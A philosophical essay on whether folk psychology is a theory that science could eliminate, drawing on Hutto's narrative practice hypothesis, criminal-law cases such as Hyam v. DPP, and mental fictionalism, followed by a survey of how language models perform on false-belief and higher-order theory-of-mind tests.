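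This defence would be unnecessary if babies could already ascribe false beliefs. Jacob argued in 2011 that they seem able to, and that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that children learn to ascribe beliefs by understanding narratives. If he is right, babies have an early form of the concept that Hutto says comes with language. Other researchers have had so much trouble repeating the infant experiments that it is too early to draw that conclusion. But Hutto's answer also needs better evidence, ideally from an experiment that shows which kind of talk gives children the idea of belief and whether they could have had it beforehand. Until then, this version of the objection leaves open whether children learn all of folk psychology from other people, though it doesn't refute the narrative practice hypothesis.

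### The first people to give reasons

A similar question arises about history, since whoever told the first story about a person's reasons could not have learned about reasons from earlier stories. Hutto answers with his myth of Jones, who learns about reasons by listening to other people's plans.

Suppose a hunter says the deer are at the river, she wants meat, and she is going to the river. She has given her reason without using any word for belief. If the deer have moved on, Jones can explain her trip by saying that she thought the deer were at the river. He gets the content of her belief from what she said. So the first accounts of reasons could have been plans spoken aloud, and nobody would have needed to hear a story about reasons beforehand.

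These speakers would have needed a complex language, so Hutto infers that the practice probably began late in human prehistory. He quotes the psychologist Katherine Nelson's guess that symbolic language, with storytelling as its central function, emerged about 35,000 years ago. The argument doesn't depend on that date, but it does assume that the hunter could make claims that might turn out to be false. Hutto and Myin would therefore still have to explain how the first claims arose.

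## Whether a practice can be eliminated: the case of the law

If reason-giving began with hunters announcing their plans, nobody had to devise a theory for it to start. Hutto thinks reason-giving still isn't a theory. Churchland's argument that beliefs don't exist depends on the premise that folk psychology is a theory, so if Hutto is right, no discovery about the brain could refute everyday reason-giving the way medical discoveries refuted belief in demons.

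The law is a good test of this claim. Courts decide every day what people believed, intended or foresaw, and send some of them to prison as a result. If those words described nothing, the mistake would matter far more in court than when friends discuss why a man left a party.

### Bishops and electrons

Theory theorists compare beliefs to electrons because both words seem to get their meaning from a network of principles. Hutto agrees that people can't explain actions by reasons unless they understand the roles that beliefs and desires play. He is even willing to suppose that scientific terms get their whole meaning from such roles. But a bishop in chess also has a role, moving and capturing diagonally, and so does a wicketkeeper in cricket. These roles exist because people follow conventions, so no experiment could show that there are no bishops or that they really move like rooks.

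With this comparison, a defender of the practice can argue as follows:

1. Evidence can refute only claims about how things are.
2. The core of folk psychology is a framework that people learn to use, and not a set of such claims.
3. Evidence therefore can't refute the core of folk psychology.

Hutto is right that a set of connected roles doesn't amount to a theory. But he adds that folk psychology isn't a game either, and this makes the second premise harder to defend. A piece of wood is a bishop in chess because the players treat it as one, but a man may have left a party to catch his train even if all the guests agree that he left because he felt insulted. So the comparison with chess protects the rule that a reason must combine a belief with a desire, but not the explanations people give by following it. Those explanations are claims about how things are, and if they were all false, the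 fact that nobody had refuted the rule would be a weak defence of the practice.

### Holding people to their reasons

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki give a different reason for thinking that folk psychology is not a theory. On their view, called mindshaping, folk psychology mainly regulates people and only secondarily describes them. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, calls this a "regulative view" of folk psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of mindshaping think that we mould one another through imitation, teaching and pressure to conform, which makes people easier to predict and cooperate with.

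Suppose a woman tells her colleagues that she thinks a bridge is unsafe and that she would never risk her life to save ten minutes. That evening they see her drive across it. Astronomers look for a mistake in their data or their theory when a planet strays from its predicted path, but the woman's colleagues are more likely to ask her to explain herself. She might say that an engineer has since reassured her, or admit that she was being silly. Próchnicki (2025), in *Normative folk psychology and legal practice*, notes that on theories of this kind, people respond to failed predictions with strategies for restoring order. Someone who expects such questions has a reason to act in line with what she says she believes, which makes her easier to understand.

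This is a good answer to Churchland's charge of stagnation, because a practice of holding people to their word can work without producing better predictions. But mindshaping still depends on facts about people. The colleagues' questions would be pointless if the woman's stated beliefs had no steady connection with her actions. The colleagues also need some way to tell whether she really thought the bridge was unsafe or was only making conversation. Similarly, drivers keep to one side of the road because of a convention, but it is still a fact that they do, and traffic police couldn't enforce the convention if they couldn't see which side a car was on.

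### An umbrella and a fire

Kurek (2023), in *Mindreading in Law*, imagines a man who leaves a party with someone else's umbrella. It is the same model as his own, except that his own doesn't open properly, and he doesn't open either umbrella before he leaves. He made a mistake if he thought the umbrella was his, but he stole it if he knew it wasn't and wanted one that worked. His movements are the same in both cases, so a court has to decide what he believed to determine whether he is a thief.

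Other crimes involve more complicated states of mind. Kurek explains that to convict someone of fraud, a court has to find that he believed what he told the victim was false, believed the deception would bring him some gain, and wanted that gain. These findings form a reason-explanation in Hutto's strict sense, since they include a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

Criminal lawyers also distinguish degrees of guilt that everyday conversation often runs together. In *subjective imputation for deliberately risky behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law lists the four mental elements of common law, the tradition to which English law belongs. In simplified form, they would apply like this to a woman who sets fire to an occupied house:

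| Mental element | What the court would have to find |
|---|---|
| Intention | She lit the fire in order to kill |
| Knowledge | She was practically certain that someone would die |
| Recklessness | She realised that someone might die and lit it anyway |
| Negligence | She didn't realise this, but a reasonable person would have |

Legal systems influenced by German doctrine recognise only two main forms of fault, intent and negligence, each with subdivisions. Where an English court would call a woman reckless, a German court might find that she intended the deaths, if she accepted that they might happen, or that she was negligent, if she trusted that they wouldn't. This supports the comparison with chess, because the two traditions divide the same cases differently and English lawyers did not discover a mental state that German lawyers had missed.

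Kurek's main example is *Hyam v. DPP*, which the House of Lords decided in 1974. Mrs Hyam, jealous of her former partner's fiancée, Mrs Booth, poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox, lit it and went home without warning anyone. Two of Mrs Booth's daughters died. Mrs Hyam said she had only wanted to frighten Mrs Booth into leaving town, but the Lords upheld her murder conviction. Lord Hailsham held that it was enough that she knew of a serious risk of death or serious injury and deliberately exposed people to it, whether or not she desired that outcome.

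Lawyers call this oblique intention, but most people would not call it intention. Kurek cites Malle and Nelson (2003), who found that people ordinarily say someone intended a result only if the person wanted it and believed the action would bring it about. English courts later adopted a stricter test than Lord Hailsham's. The change concerned what should count as intention for a murder charge, and was not prompted by any discovery about Mrs Hyam's brain.

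But the judges could not settle by definition whether Mrs Hyam foresaw the danger. Kurek reports that she admitted realising the fire would endanger anyone inside, but said she had thought the house was empty. If she did think so, it is hard to see how she could have known that she was likely to hurt someone. Kurek suggests that the judges and jury imagined what they would have realised in her place. That method fails if she saw things differently from them, and choosing a different legal tradition would not correct the error.

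### How lawyers refine everyday psychology

Próchnicki regards legal practice as a special case of folk psychology in which people attribute mental states unusually explicitly and the rules openly serve to regulate conduct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, lawyers turn everyday notions such as belief and intention into formal categories, which then guide how people behave. For example, a driver who learns that courts punish recklessness may start to ask himself which risks he is taking. On this account, scientific findings won't displace folk psychology from the law. Lawyers should test and revise their categories by how well they serve the law's changing needs, taking account of what scientists learn about minds.

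*Law, Folk Psychology and Cognitive Science* (2021), a chapter in a collection edited by Bartosz Brożek, Jaap Hage and Nicole Vincent, similarly argues that the legal understanding of the mind is rooted in common sense. It adds that losing folk psychology would cripple legal practice, so anyone who wants to get rid of it should propose a replacement. Kurek describes several ways lawyers have developed everyday ideas about the mind. They elaborate some, as when they hold that strong emotion weakens self-control, and refine others, as when they separate premeditated from unpremeditated acts. With oblique intention, they contradict everyday usage.

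Research on memory shows that some common-sense beliefs that lawyers rely on can be false. In an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, which Kurek describes, people watched a film of a car accident and then estimated how fast the cars had been going. Those asked about cars that had "smashed into" each other gave higher estimates than those asked about cars that had "hit" each other. A week later, people who had heard "smashed" were much more likely to report seeing broken glass, although there was none in the film. According to Kurek, most ordinary people did not know that later information could distort a memory in this way, and the law did not allow for it, so courts had relied too heavily on eyewitnesses. Lawyers increasingly take this research into account.

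Psychologists refuted a common assumption about memory, but nobody concluded that witnesses have no memories. In this respect, memory is more like light, which people still believed in after correcting many old ideas about it, than like demons, which they stopped believing in. The episode also shows that even if folk psychology is a practice, its users rely on generalisations that evidence can overturn.

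### What would happen to a verdict

Eliminativism claims that no inner states correspond to words such as "believed" and "intended". The philosopher Katrina Sifferd has argued that if folk psychology is a poor theory of how minds work, criminal courts may be judging guilt poorly. Jakubiec and Janik (2017), in *Folk Psychology and Law*, reply that the law would have no real problem even if eliminativism were true. They think that lawyers should drop a concept only when it stops being useful, and that "intent" is very useful. In their view, legal concepts are meant to regulate behaviour efficiently rather than to describe reality. They add that legislators could justifiably change the law if most people came to accept eliminativism, but that until then the law should use the concepts people think with.

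The history of witchcraft shows what is wrong with this reply. For centuries, European courts convicted people of witchcraft. The trials regulated behaviour, most people accepted the concept, and judges had elaborate rules for applying it. But nobody had the powers the concept required, so everyone convicted of using them was innocent. In the 1730s, the British Parliament abolished the crime and made it an offence to pretend to have such powers. By Jakubiec and Janik's standard, there was nothing wrong with the old law until public opinion changed. They concede that archaic ideas about the world can make laws worse, but that concession makes it harder to claim that the truth of eliminativism wouldn't matter.

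Practices can therefore rest on false presuppositions, and people can be right to abandon them for that reason. Whether criminal trials rest on one depends on what "no inner state" means. Suppose neuroscientists find nothing in the brain of the man with the umbrella that has the content that the umbrella is his. A court could still ask whether he had noticed that his own umbrella was broken, whether he hid the one he took, and whether he returned it when the owner called, and the answers would help distinguish a thief from an absent-minded guest. If having a belief depends on what a person is ready to say and do, and on having joined a community that gives reasons, the man could have believed the umbrella was his without any such brain state.

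If these facts were unconnected, people who had just heard that an umbrella wasn't theirs would be as likely to take it as people who hadn't, and what they had been told would have no bearing on whether they later gave it back. The word "knew" would then mark no difference between one defendant and another, and a court that punished only those who "knew" would be acting as unjustly as one that punished witches. This possibility is hard to take seriously, because telling people whose umbrella it is usually does change what they do. But the law depends on that fact, and the fact is not a convention.

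### The word "because"

An eliminativist could object that a pattern in what the man says and does isn't what people mean by a belief. When we say that he took the umbrella *because* he thought it was his, we seem to be naming an inner cause. The philosopher Frances Egan made this point in 1995 with the sentence "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health". She saw no reason to think that "because" works differently there than when we say a fire started because the electrical system was overloaded. In a 2024 book, Krzysztof Posłajko uses her analysis to argue that the everyday concept of belief is seriously mistaken in treating beliefs as internal states that cause behaviour. He accepts that beliefs exist, but only in an undemanding sense.

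Kalis replies in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)* that everyday causal talk is "light" and that people who use it are not relying on any theory of causation. Egan herself held that such talk commits nobody to a particular account of how the mind is built. Komorowska-Mach adds that philosophers mistake convenient ways of speaking for a belief in inner entities. This seems right about the friend who explains why the man left the party, since he probably doesn't think he is saying anything about brain states.

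But even light causal talk can be false. Suppose the man felt insulted and wanted to avoid further insults, and also wanted to catch the last train and believed it was about to leave. Either reason would make sense of his leaving. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason, and that the natural way to explain the difference involves causes. The friend's explanation implies at least that the insult made a difference, so that without it the man might have stayed and taken a taxi. That claim doesn't require contentful brain states, but it goes beyond saying that leaving was reasonable. Kalis has therefore shown that the friend assumes less than some philosophers suppose, but the friend still makes a claim about why something happened, and evidence could show that it is wrong.

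### A theory learned from stories

Søren Overgaard and John Michael raise another objection to the immunity argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that the narrative practice hypothesis can work only if children acquire a theory from stories, and not just practical know-how. In *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research* (2015), they define theory theory broadly, as the view that we understand minds by using a rich body of information about how mental states relate to one another, to behaviour and to the environment. A child who has learned from "Little Red Riding Hood" that people do what they think will get them what they want has such information, so on this definition Hutto has given an account of where the theory comes from.

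Hutto can reply that the pattern is in the stories and in the way people talk, and that a child can follow it without storing it as a set of principles. A child can learn to form plurals without having any rule in mind. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain how she applies the pattern to a cousin who has never appeared in a story. She must have retained something general, and calling it know-how doesn't explain what it is.

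Even so, Overgaard and Michael's objection gives Churchland less support than he needs. An experienced chess player also has a rich body of information about how pieces are connected, and by this standard she has a theory of chess. Someone can therefore have a theory in the broad sense that scientists could not refute. The child's information can be refuted because it is about people, who might not behave as the stories suggest. She would be equally open to refutation if she had only know-how, because a skill can also fail to fit the world, as when a sailor steers by landmarks that have moved. So whether the word "theory" applies matters less than Hutto and his critics assume.

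### Ratcliffe's doubt

Matthew Ratcliffe thinks both sides are arguing about something that hardly exists. On his account, philosophers invented folk psychology. When we look closely at how people understand one another, he argues, we find them responding to situations, roles, moods and shared projects rather than attributing beliefs and desires in the standard way. Hutto calls this a "new-order eliminativist challenge". Churchland wanted to eliminate beliefs, whereas Ratcliffe doubts there is any well-defined skill of explaining actions by beliefs and desires. If he is right, the narrative practice hypothesis is mistaken in assuming that children acquire such a skill.

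Observations from other cultures support part of this. Kalis cites an ethnography of communities in the Moroccan High Atlas, where people generally explain one another's behaviour by mentioning other behaviour or someone's appearance, for example that a man is unshaven. They seldom mention beliefs or intentions.

Hutto already accepts that people seldom need reason-explanations, but he maintains that unexpected actions still require one. A skill such as first aid can be well defined even if people seldom use it.

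A fraud trial is good evidence for Hutto. The prosecutor has to show what the defendant believed and wanted, and how the two fit together, and jurors with no training in philosophy have to follow the argument. They couldn't do so if the belief-desire pattern existed only in philosophy books. However, Ratcliffe could say that courts have trained people to ask these questions, and that a trial is a poor guide to how people ordinarily understand each other. Próchnicki's view that the law shapes minds makes this objection harder to dismiss. The trial shows that people can explain actions by beliefs and desires, but not that this skill is central to everyday life.

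### Pretending that people have beliefs

Mental fictionalists accept much of the eliminativist's conclusion but want to keep the practice. Adam Toon, who defends a version of the view in a 2023 book, thinks that there are no inner states with content, but that talking *as if* people had them is an extremely useful metaphor. Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, recommends the view to eliminativists as a way to avoid refuting themselves. Eliminativists can treat a statement about belief as if it began with a storytelling phrase, such as "according to folk psychology", and so keep making such statements without claiming that beliefs exist.

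The standard objection is that pretending is itself a mental state with content. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone represents the banana as something it isn't. If nobody has contentful states, it seems nobody can pretend that anyone has them, and fictionalism fails. Toon answers that the ability to use metaphors doesn't directly depend on the kind of states he regards as fictional. Hutto and Myin must similarly explain how people came to say contentful things without already having contentful thoughts.

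Hutto's own criticism, published in 2025, is that fictions about the mind can carry misleading philosophical pictures, such as the picture of beliefs as objects inside the head. He therefore thinks that anyone who uses these fictions should add a "Santa Clause", an explicit reminder that the fiction doesn't explain anything or commit the speaker to the existence of the things it describes. Parents who discuss what Santa will bring don't need reminding that he isn't real, but philosophers and psychologists often forget that they are using a fiction when they talk about inner representations.

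Such a clause would be unacceptable in court. Lawyers do use fictions, and the "reasonable person" in the test for negligence may be one, but everyone understands that this person is a standard for judging the defendant. A judge can't send the man with the umbrella to prison because, according to a useful fiction, he knew it wasn't his. This shows what a fictionalist would have to give up, though not that fictionalism is false. It also gives Hutto an advantage, because on his view of the practice it can be literally true that the man knew.

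### What the practice is safe from

Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski report in *Unreal Beliefs* that hardly anyone now defends radical eliminativism, mainly because the concepts of folk psychology seem indispensable in everyday life and in the sciences of the mind. This is a reason to expect the practice to last, but it isn't a guarantee, or evidence that beliefs exist. Courts already convict people of some offences, such as speeding, without asking what they believed. A government could extend this rule to theft and homicide, and over time people might stop asking about reasons in other settings too. The practice would then fall out of use without any theory having been refuted.

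The immunity argument gives folk psychology some protection against replacement by neuroscience. A court couldn't work out from a complete description of Mrs Hyam's brain how much foresight should count as intention, because that depends on what people want the law to do. *Criminal Law and Cognitive Science* (2016) also points out that cognitive scientists have no alternative or unified vocabulary to replace the law's mental terms. Brain research could still help a court decide whether a particular defendant was able to foresee a danger, but it would then support the practice, as memory research does, rather than replace it.

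The argument does not rule out that reason-explanations are false. A friend can be wrong about why someone left a party, a court can be wrong about what a defendant knew, and common sense was wrong about memory. What people say they believe could even have no consistent connection with what they do. If scientists found this, they would have shown that reason-explanations are false, regardless of how children learn to give them.

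## Language models answering questions about characters' beliefs

Children learn to give reasons in conversation, but a large language model is first trained on text alone, including fairy tales, court reports and probably accounts of the Maxi experiment. Researchers have tested these models with the stories that psychologists use to test children, partly to find out how much anyone could learn about minds from words.

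### Results from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Shima Rahimi Moghaddam and Christopher Honey of Johns Hopkins University asked GPT-4 and three GPT-3.5 models what people in short stories knew or believed. GPT-4 got nearly 80% of the answers right, compared with 87% for people. The researchers then added two worked examples with the reasoning written out and told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's score rose to 100%, and two of the three GPT-3.5 models passed 80%. A low score can therefore reflect how researchers ask a question as well as what a model can do.

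Results also depend on how the tasks are scored. The psychologist Michal Kosinski first reported that a GPT-3.5 model passed 93% of false-belief tasks, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares to the level of a nine-year-old. For the version Kosinski published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. Each task had eight versions, two with a false belief and six without, and a model had to get all eight right. The same GPT-3.5 model solved only 20% of these tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds solve, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

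Broader comparisons gave mixed results. Max van Duijn and colleagues compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10. Models trained further to follow instructions often did as well as the children or better, but models trained only to predict text did worse. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on a battery of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), Llama 2 outperformed people only at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that this success was an illusion, because Llama 2 tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story said.

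Cameron Jones, Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen published EPITOME, a set of six experiments, in 2024. Models matched people in several of the experiments but made systematic errors in others, especially when they had to infer what a speaker meant from the speaker's state of mind. All these models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones.

### Changing one detail

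A model could answer correctly about Maxi just because it has learned how such stories usually end. Researchers test for this by changing a detail that affects what the character knows. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. David stores wine for a party in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. While he is out buying snacks, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool it. David comes home and wants to put out the wine, and the question is where he thinks it is.

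The answer is the garage, but some simple rules would also produce that answer without any attention to what David has found out. The table compares three such rules across three versions of the story:

| Version | Where David thinks the wine is | Rule: name the first place | Rule: name the real place | Rule: name the first place if he went out, otherwise the real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David is out when Marta moves the wine | Garage | Garage | Fridge | Garage |
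| David watches Marta move the wine | Fridge | Garage | Fridge | Fridge |
| David is out, but Marta texts him that she has moved it | Fridge | Garage | Fridge | Garage |

Each rule gets at least one version wrong, but a reader who keeps track of what David knows gets all three right. Trott and colleagues used the first two versions. The third resembles stories that the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered in 2023. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 passed many original stories like this one but failed the altered versions. The model had apparently learned that such stories involve a mistake. The version of the Maxi story with a third hiding place suggested that some young children may do something similar.

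Much smaller models can now handle at least some changes of this kind. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses test items in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw made one model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings) switch its answer about what Carol thinks in 99% of cases. Every item mentions both colours and the order of the painters varies, so a model can't succeed by repeating the only colour or the last one. Models with 3 billion parameters were unreliable, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes.

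Steele and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of these answers. They used items that state both Anna's belief about the cup's colour and its real colour. One part of the model's internal activity held the colour, and another determined whether the answer would give Anna's belief or the truth. When they removed the second part in one model, that model's accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero.

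An earlier experiment by Wentao Zhu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained probes that could read from a model's activity both what a character believed and what the reader knew to be true. Together, these results are evidence that the models do more than match whole stories to memorised answers. But Steele and colleagues used only a few short templates and did not test whether a model could predict what Carol would do. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes leading models as brittle when researchers change the format of a test.

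### How much word statistics explain

Trott and colleagues wanted to know how far patterns in language could account for people's answers. They tested 41 models whose internal settings are public, using 12 scenarios like the wine story in 16 versions each. The versions varied whether the character saw the move, which place the story mentioned first and last, and whether the final sentence was about what the character thinks or where the character looks. Instead of asking a question, the researchers measured how likely each model made the two possible endings:

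*log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)*

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.6 and "fridge" 0.2, the log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. The log odds are positive when "garage" is more probable and negative when "fridge" is. A model sensitive to David's knowledge should have lower log odds when he watches Marta move the wine than when he doesn't.

Fourteen of the 41 models showed this sensitivity reliably. The best model favoured the right place 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%, not far above chance. The 613 people who each completed one story were right 82.7% of the time. Model accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

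The researchers then checked whether a model's log odds could fully predict people's answers. For every model, knowing whether David had seen the move still improved the prediction. So the word statistics these models had learned explain some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to what a character knows.

Word statistics better explained a subtler effect. People were more likely to name the wine's old location when the sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it began "David looks for the wine in the". Most models showed the same tendency, and the effect size in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. One explanation is that speakers often choose "thinks" when the person may be wrong, and a learner could pick this up just from where the word occurs.

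The gap between models and people is weaker evidence that language is not enough. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, which they accept might do better, but testing those models wouldn't settle the question, because their developers also train them in other ways and publish few details. These models also learned from far more words than a person hears in a lifetime, so even a perfect score would show only that word statistics can be enough for some learner, not that a child could manage with the words she hears.

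### Beliefs about beliefs

Adults also follow stories in which one person has a view about another person's view. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote seven stories of about 200 words and asked whether statements about the characters were true or false. They count the reader's own state of mind as the first order, so a statement about what David thinks is second-order, and a statement about what Marta believes David thinks is third-order. They collected more than 29,000 answers from adults in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and the two best models:

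| Order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Third | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| Fourth | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| Fifth | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| Sixth | 93 | 71 | 82 |
| Overall | 89 | 84 | 90 |

Street and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reached adult level overall and exceeded it at the sixth order. The second claim is doubtful, because the difference at that order was not statistically significant and rests on only 14 statements. People did significantly better at the fifth order. The figures for people show how often the majority was right, which may differ from how often a typical adult was right. However, the researchers queried GPT-4 no later than January 2024 and gave it no chance to reason step by step, so newer models could do better.

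A more serious problem is that a complicated question may have a simple answer. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, and each knew the others were watching, the answer is simply where it went. You and colleagues therefore count the different events a reader needs. One event settles where Amy thinks the cake is, another may settle where she thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on down the chain:

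*effective order = number of different events that settle these beliefs*

In the simple version, one event settles all four beliefs, so the effective order is 1. It is 4 only if each step depends on a different event. In Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, You and colleagues found that only 2.5% of the questions with four nested beliefs had an effective order of 4. They found no statement with an effective order above 3 in the stories by Street and colleagues. Sometimes the story states what one character thinks about another's thoughts. GPT-4's sixth-order score is therefore weak evidence that it can track a long chain of separate beliefs, and so are people's scores.

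You and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions in which every step depends on a different event. In September 2026 they put these to four recent models, which had to answer in their own words and without extended reasoning. Here the first order is simply what a character believes. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
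| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The last row comes from only 20 people, who answered questions on three of the stories and couldn't look back at the text. It shows that the questions are hard to answer from memory, but it is too limited to show that models are better than people.

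The low scores for models also depend on the test conditions. When the researchers let the four models reason at length, average accuracy was 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. On the prose versions of the stories, which included some easier questions, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 92.4% when it could choose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell. Options can help a model eliminate wrong answers, so 92.4% may overstate how well Claude Opus 5.5 follows the chain of beliefs, but 34.0% may understate it.

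In two smaller models that You and colleagues examined more closely, many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter question. Asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, such a model might say where Ben thinks it is. In another experiment, the researchers had the four leading models only list who saw or heard what, and a simple program worked out the answers. With extended reasoning switched on, this raised accuracy to 83.2% at the fourth order and 85.8% at the fifth. Evidently the models could often extract the relevant facts from a story even when they failed to combine them.

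### From a belief to an action

Saying what a character believes is different from predicting what the character will do. In one story from SimpleToM, a test by Yuling Gu and colleagues, Mary takes a can of crisps to the supermarket till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. A model has to answer whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable.

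Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave the test to three small models. Llama-3.1-8B was right 99.4% of the time about what characters knew but only 28.9% of the time about what they would do. Each question had two options, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The model seems to have predicted actions as if the characters knew what the reader knew, despite its accurate answers about what the characters knew.

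A reminder of the character's state of mind raised the score for predicting actions to 63.2%, and a little extra training on related questions brought it to 69.7%. This suggests the model could make some use of the belief if something drew attention to it. Worked examples raised the score for predicting actions to 66.0%, but lowered the score for judging whether an action was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. Hutto finds a similar gap in children who can attribute a belief before they understand how it gives someone a reason. The largest of the three models has only 20 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to leading models.

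Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested larger models on a reversed false-belief task, in which the model has to cause a character's false belief rather than read about one. To make Liam falsely believe that Ava is in the break room, for instance, it can send both of them there, take Liam out, and then move Ava somewhere else. The model can move people and objects but can't tell anyone anything. Some goals require one character to have a false belief about another's belief, or require several beliefs at once.

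GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than people. The 40 human participants had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind. The participants' performance varied less between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, than that of any model. When goals involved false beliefs, most of the newer models did much worse at bringing about a situation than at answering questions about a matching story, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 also outperformed people at a version of rock-paper-scissors by adjusting to how far ahead its opponent was thinking.

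These tasks are harder to pass with a rule about how false-belief stories end, because the model has to produce the events itself. The tasks still test only the link from what people see to what they believe, since Liam doesn't want anything and never acts on his belief.

### Asking for the reason

Few of these experiments ask a model why someone did something. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) come closest in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They define a theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and they think a genuine one should make sensible predictions, apply to different situations, and support inferences from mental states to actions and back.

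In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied what the containers really held, what Jason believed they held, and which fruit he liked, which gave 243 combinations. If he thinks the box has only oranges, dislikes oranges, and thinks the basket has apples, he should walk to the basket. GPT-4o's predictions matched a formula that combined beliefs, desires and effort better than formulas that left one of these out. This is some evidence that its answers reflected how beliefs and desires combine, although in 85% of the combinations the right prediction was that Jason would go to the nearer container, the box.

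The second setting has the same structure but different details. Jason is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and he has beliefs about which is a romance and which is an action film. A model with a general understanding of action should make matching predictions in both settings. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match.

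The researchers also reversed the question by giving GPT-4o Jason's action and asking what he believed, what he liked, or both. Its answers about belief matched fairly well across the two settings, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 when GPT-4o had to supply the belief and the desire together. When the researchers fed its answers back in, GPT-4o often failed to predict the action those answers were supposed to explain. For example, it might attribute Jason's crossing the room to a particular belief and desire, but predict from the same belief and desire that he would stay put.

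Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o succeeds at social tasks without an abstract or consistent theory of mind. Their evidence of inconsistency is more convincing than their comparison between settings, because waiting 85 minutes for a film is a greater burden than walking across a room, and a sensible person might treat the two choices differently. They also report no results from people on the same questions, so we don't know how consistent people would be. They tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, though they expect other models to behave similarly.

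In some of the older batteries, models also had to give reasons. Strachan's, van Duijn's and EPITOME all included Happé's Strange Stories, and GPT-4 scored higher than people on these in Strachan and colleagues' study. But the stories are mostly about things people say, many follow familiar social patterns, and a good answer doesn't have to mention the character's belief, as in the story about the aunt's hat.

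A better test would combine an open question with an altered story. If David goes to the garage after Marta has moved the wine while he was away, a model should explain that he thought the wine was there and wanted to set it out. If he watched her move it and goes to the garage anyway, that explanation is wrong, and the model would have to find another in the story, such as his wanting the folding chairs for the party.

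## Whether a model trained on text takes part in the practice

In 2007, Hutto borrowed a term from machine learning when he wrote that children's stories about people who act for reasons provide the "training set" a child needs to understand reasons. He supported this with the work of the psychologist Jeffrey Elman, who had shown that simple artificial neural networks could learn to tell nouns from verbs and to handle clauses inside other clauses. Hutto thinks the pattern connecting belief, desire and action is simpler than even the most basic pattern in grammar.

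If he is right, a system that has learned grammar from a vast amount of text, much of it narrative, should also have learned how beliefs and desires combine. The experiment with Jason and the fruit only partly supports this. GPT-4o's predictions reflected Jason's beliefs and desires together, but it often failed to predict the action that its own explanation was meant to explain. That is a poor result, because this pattern is simpler than grammar, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

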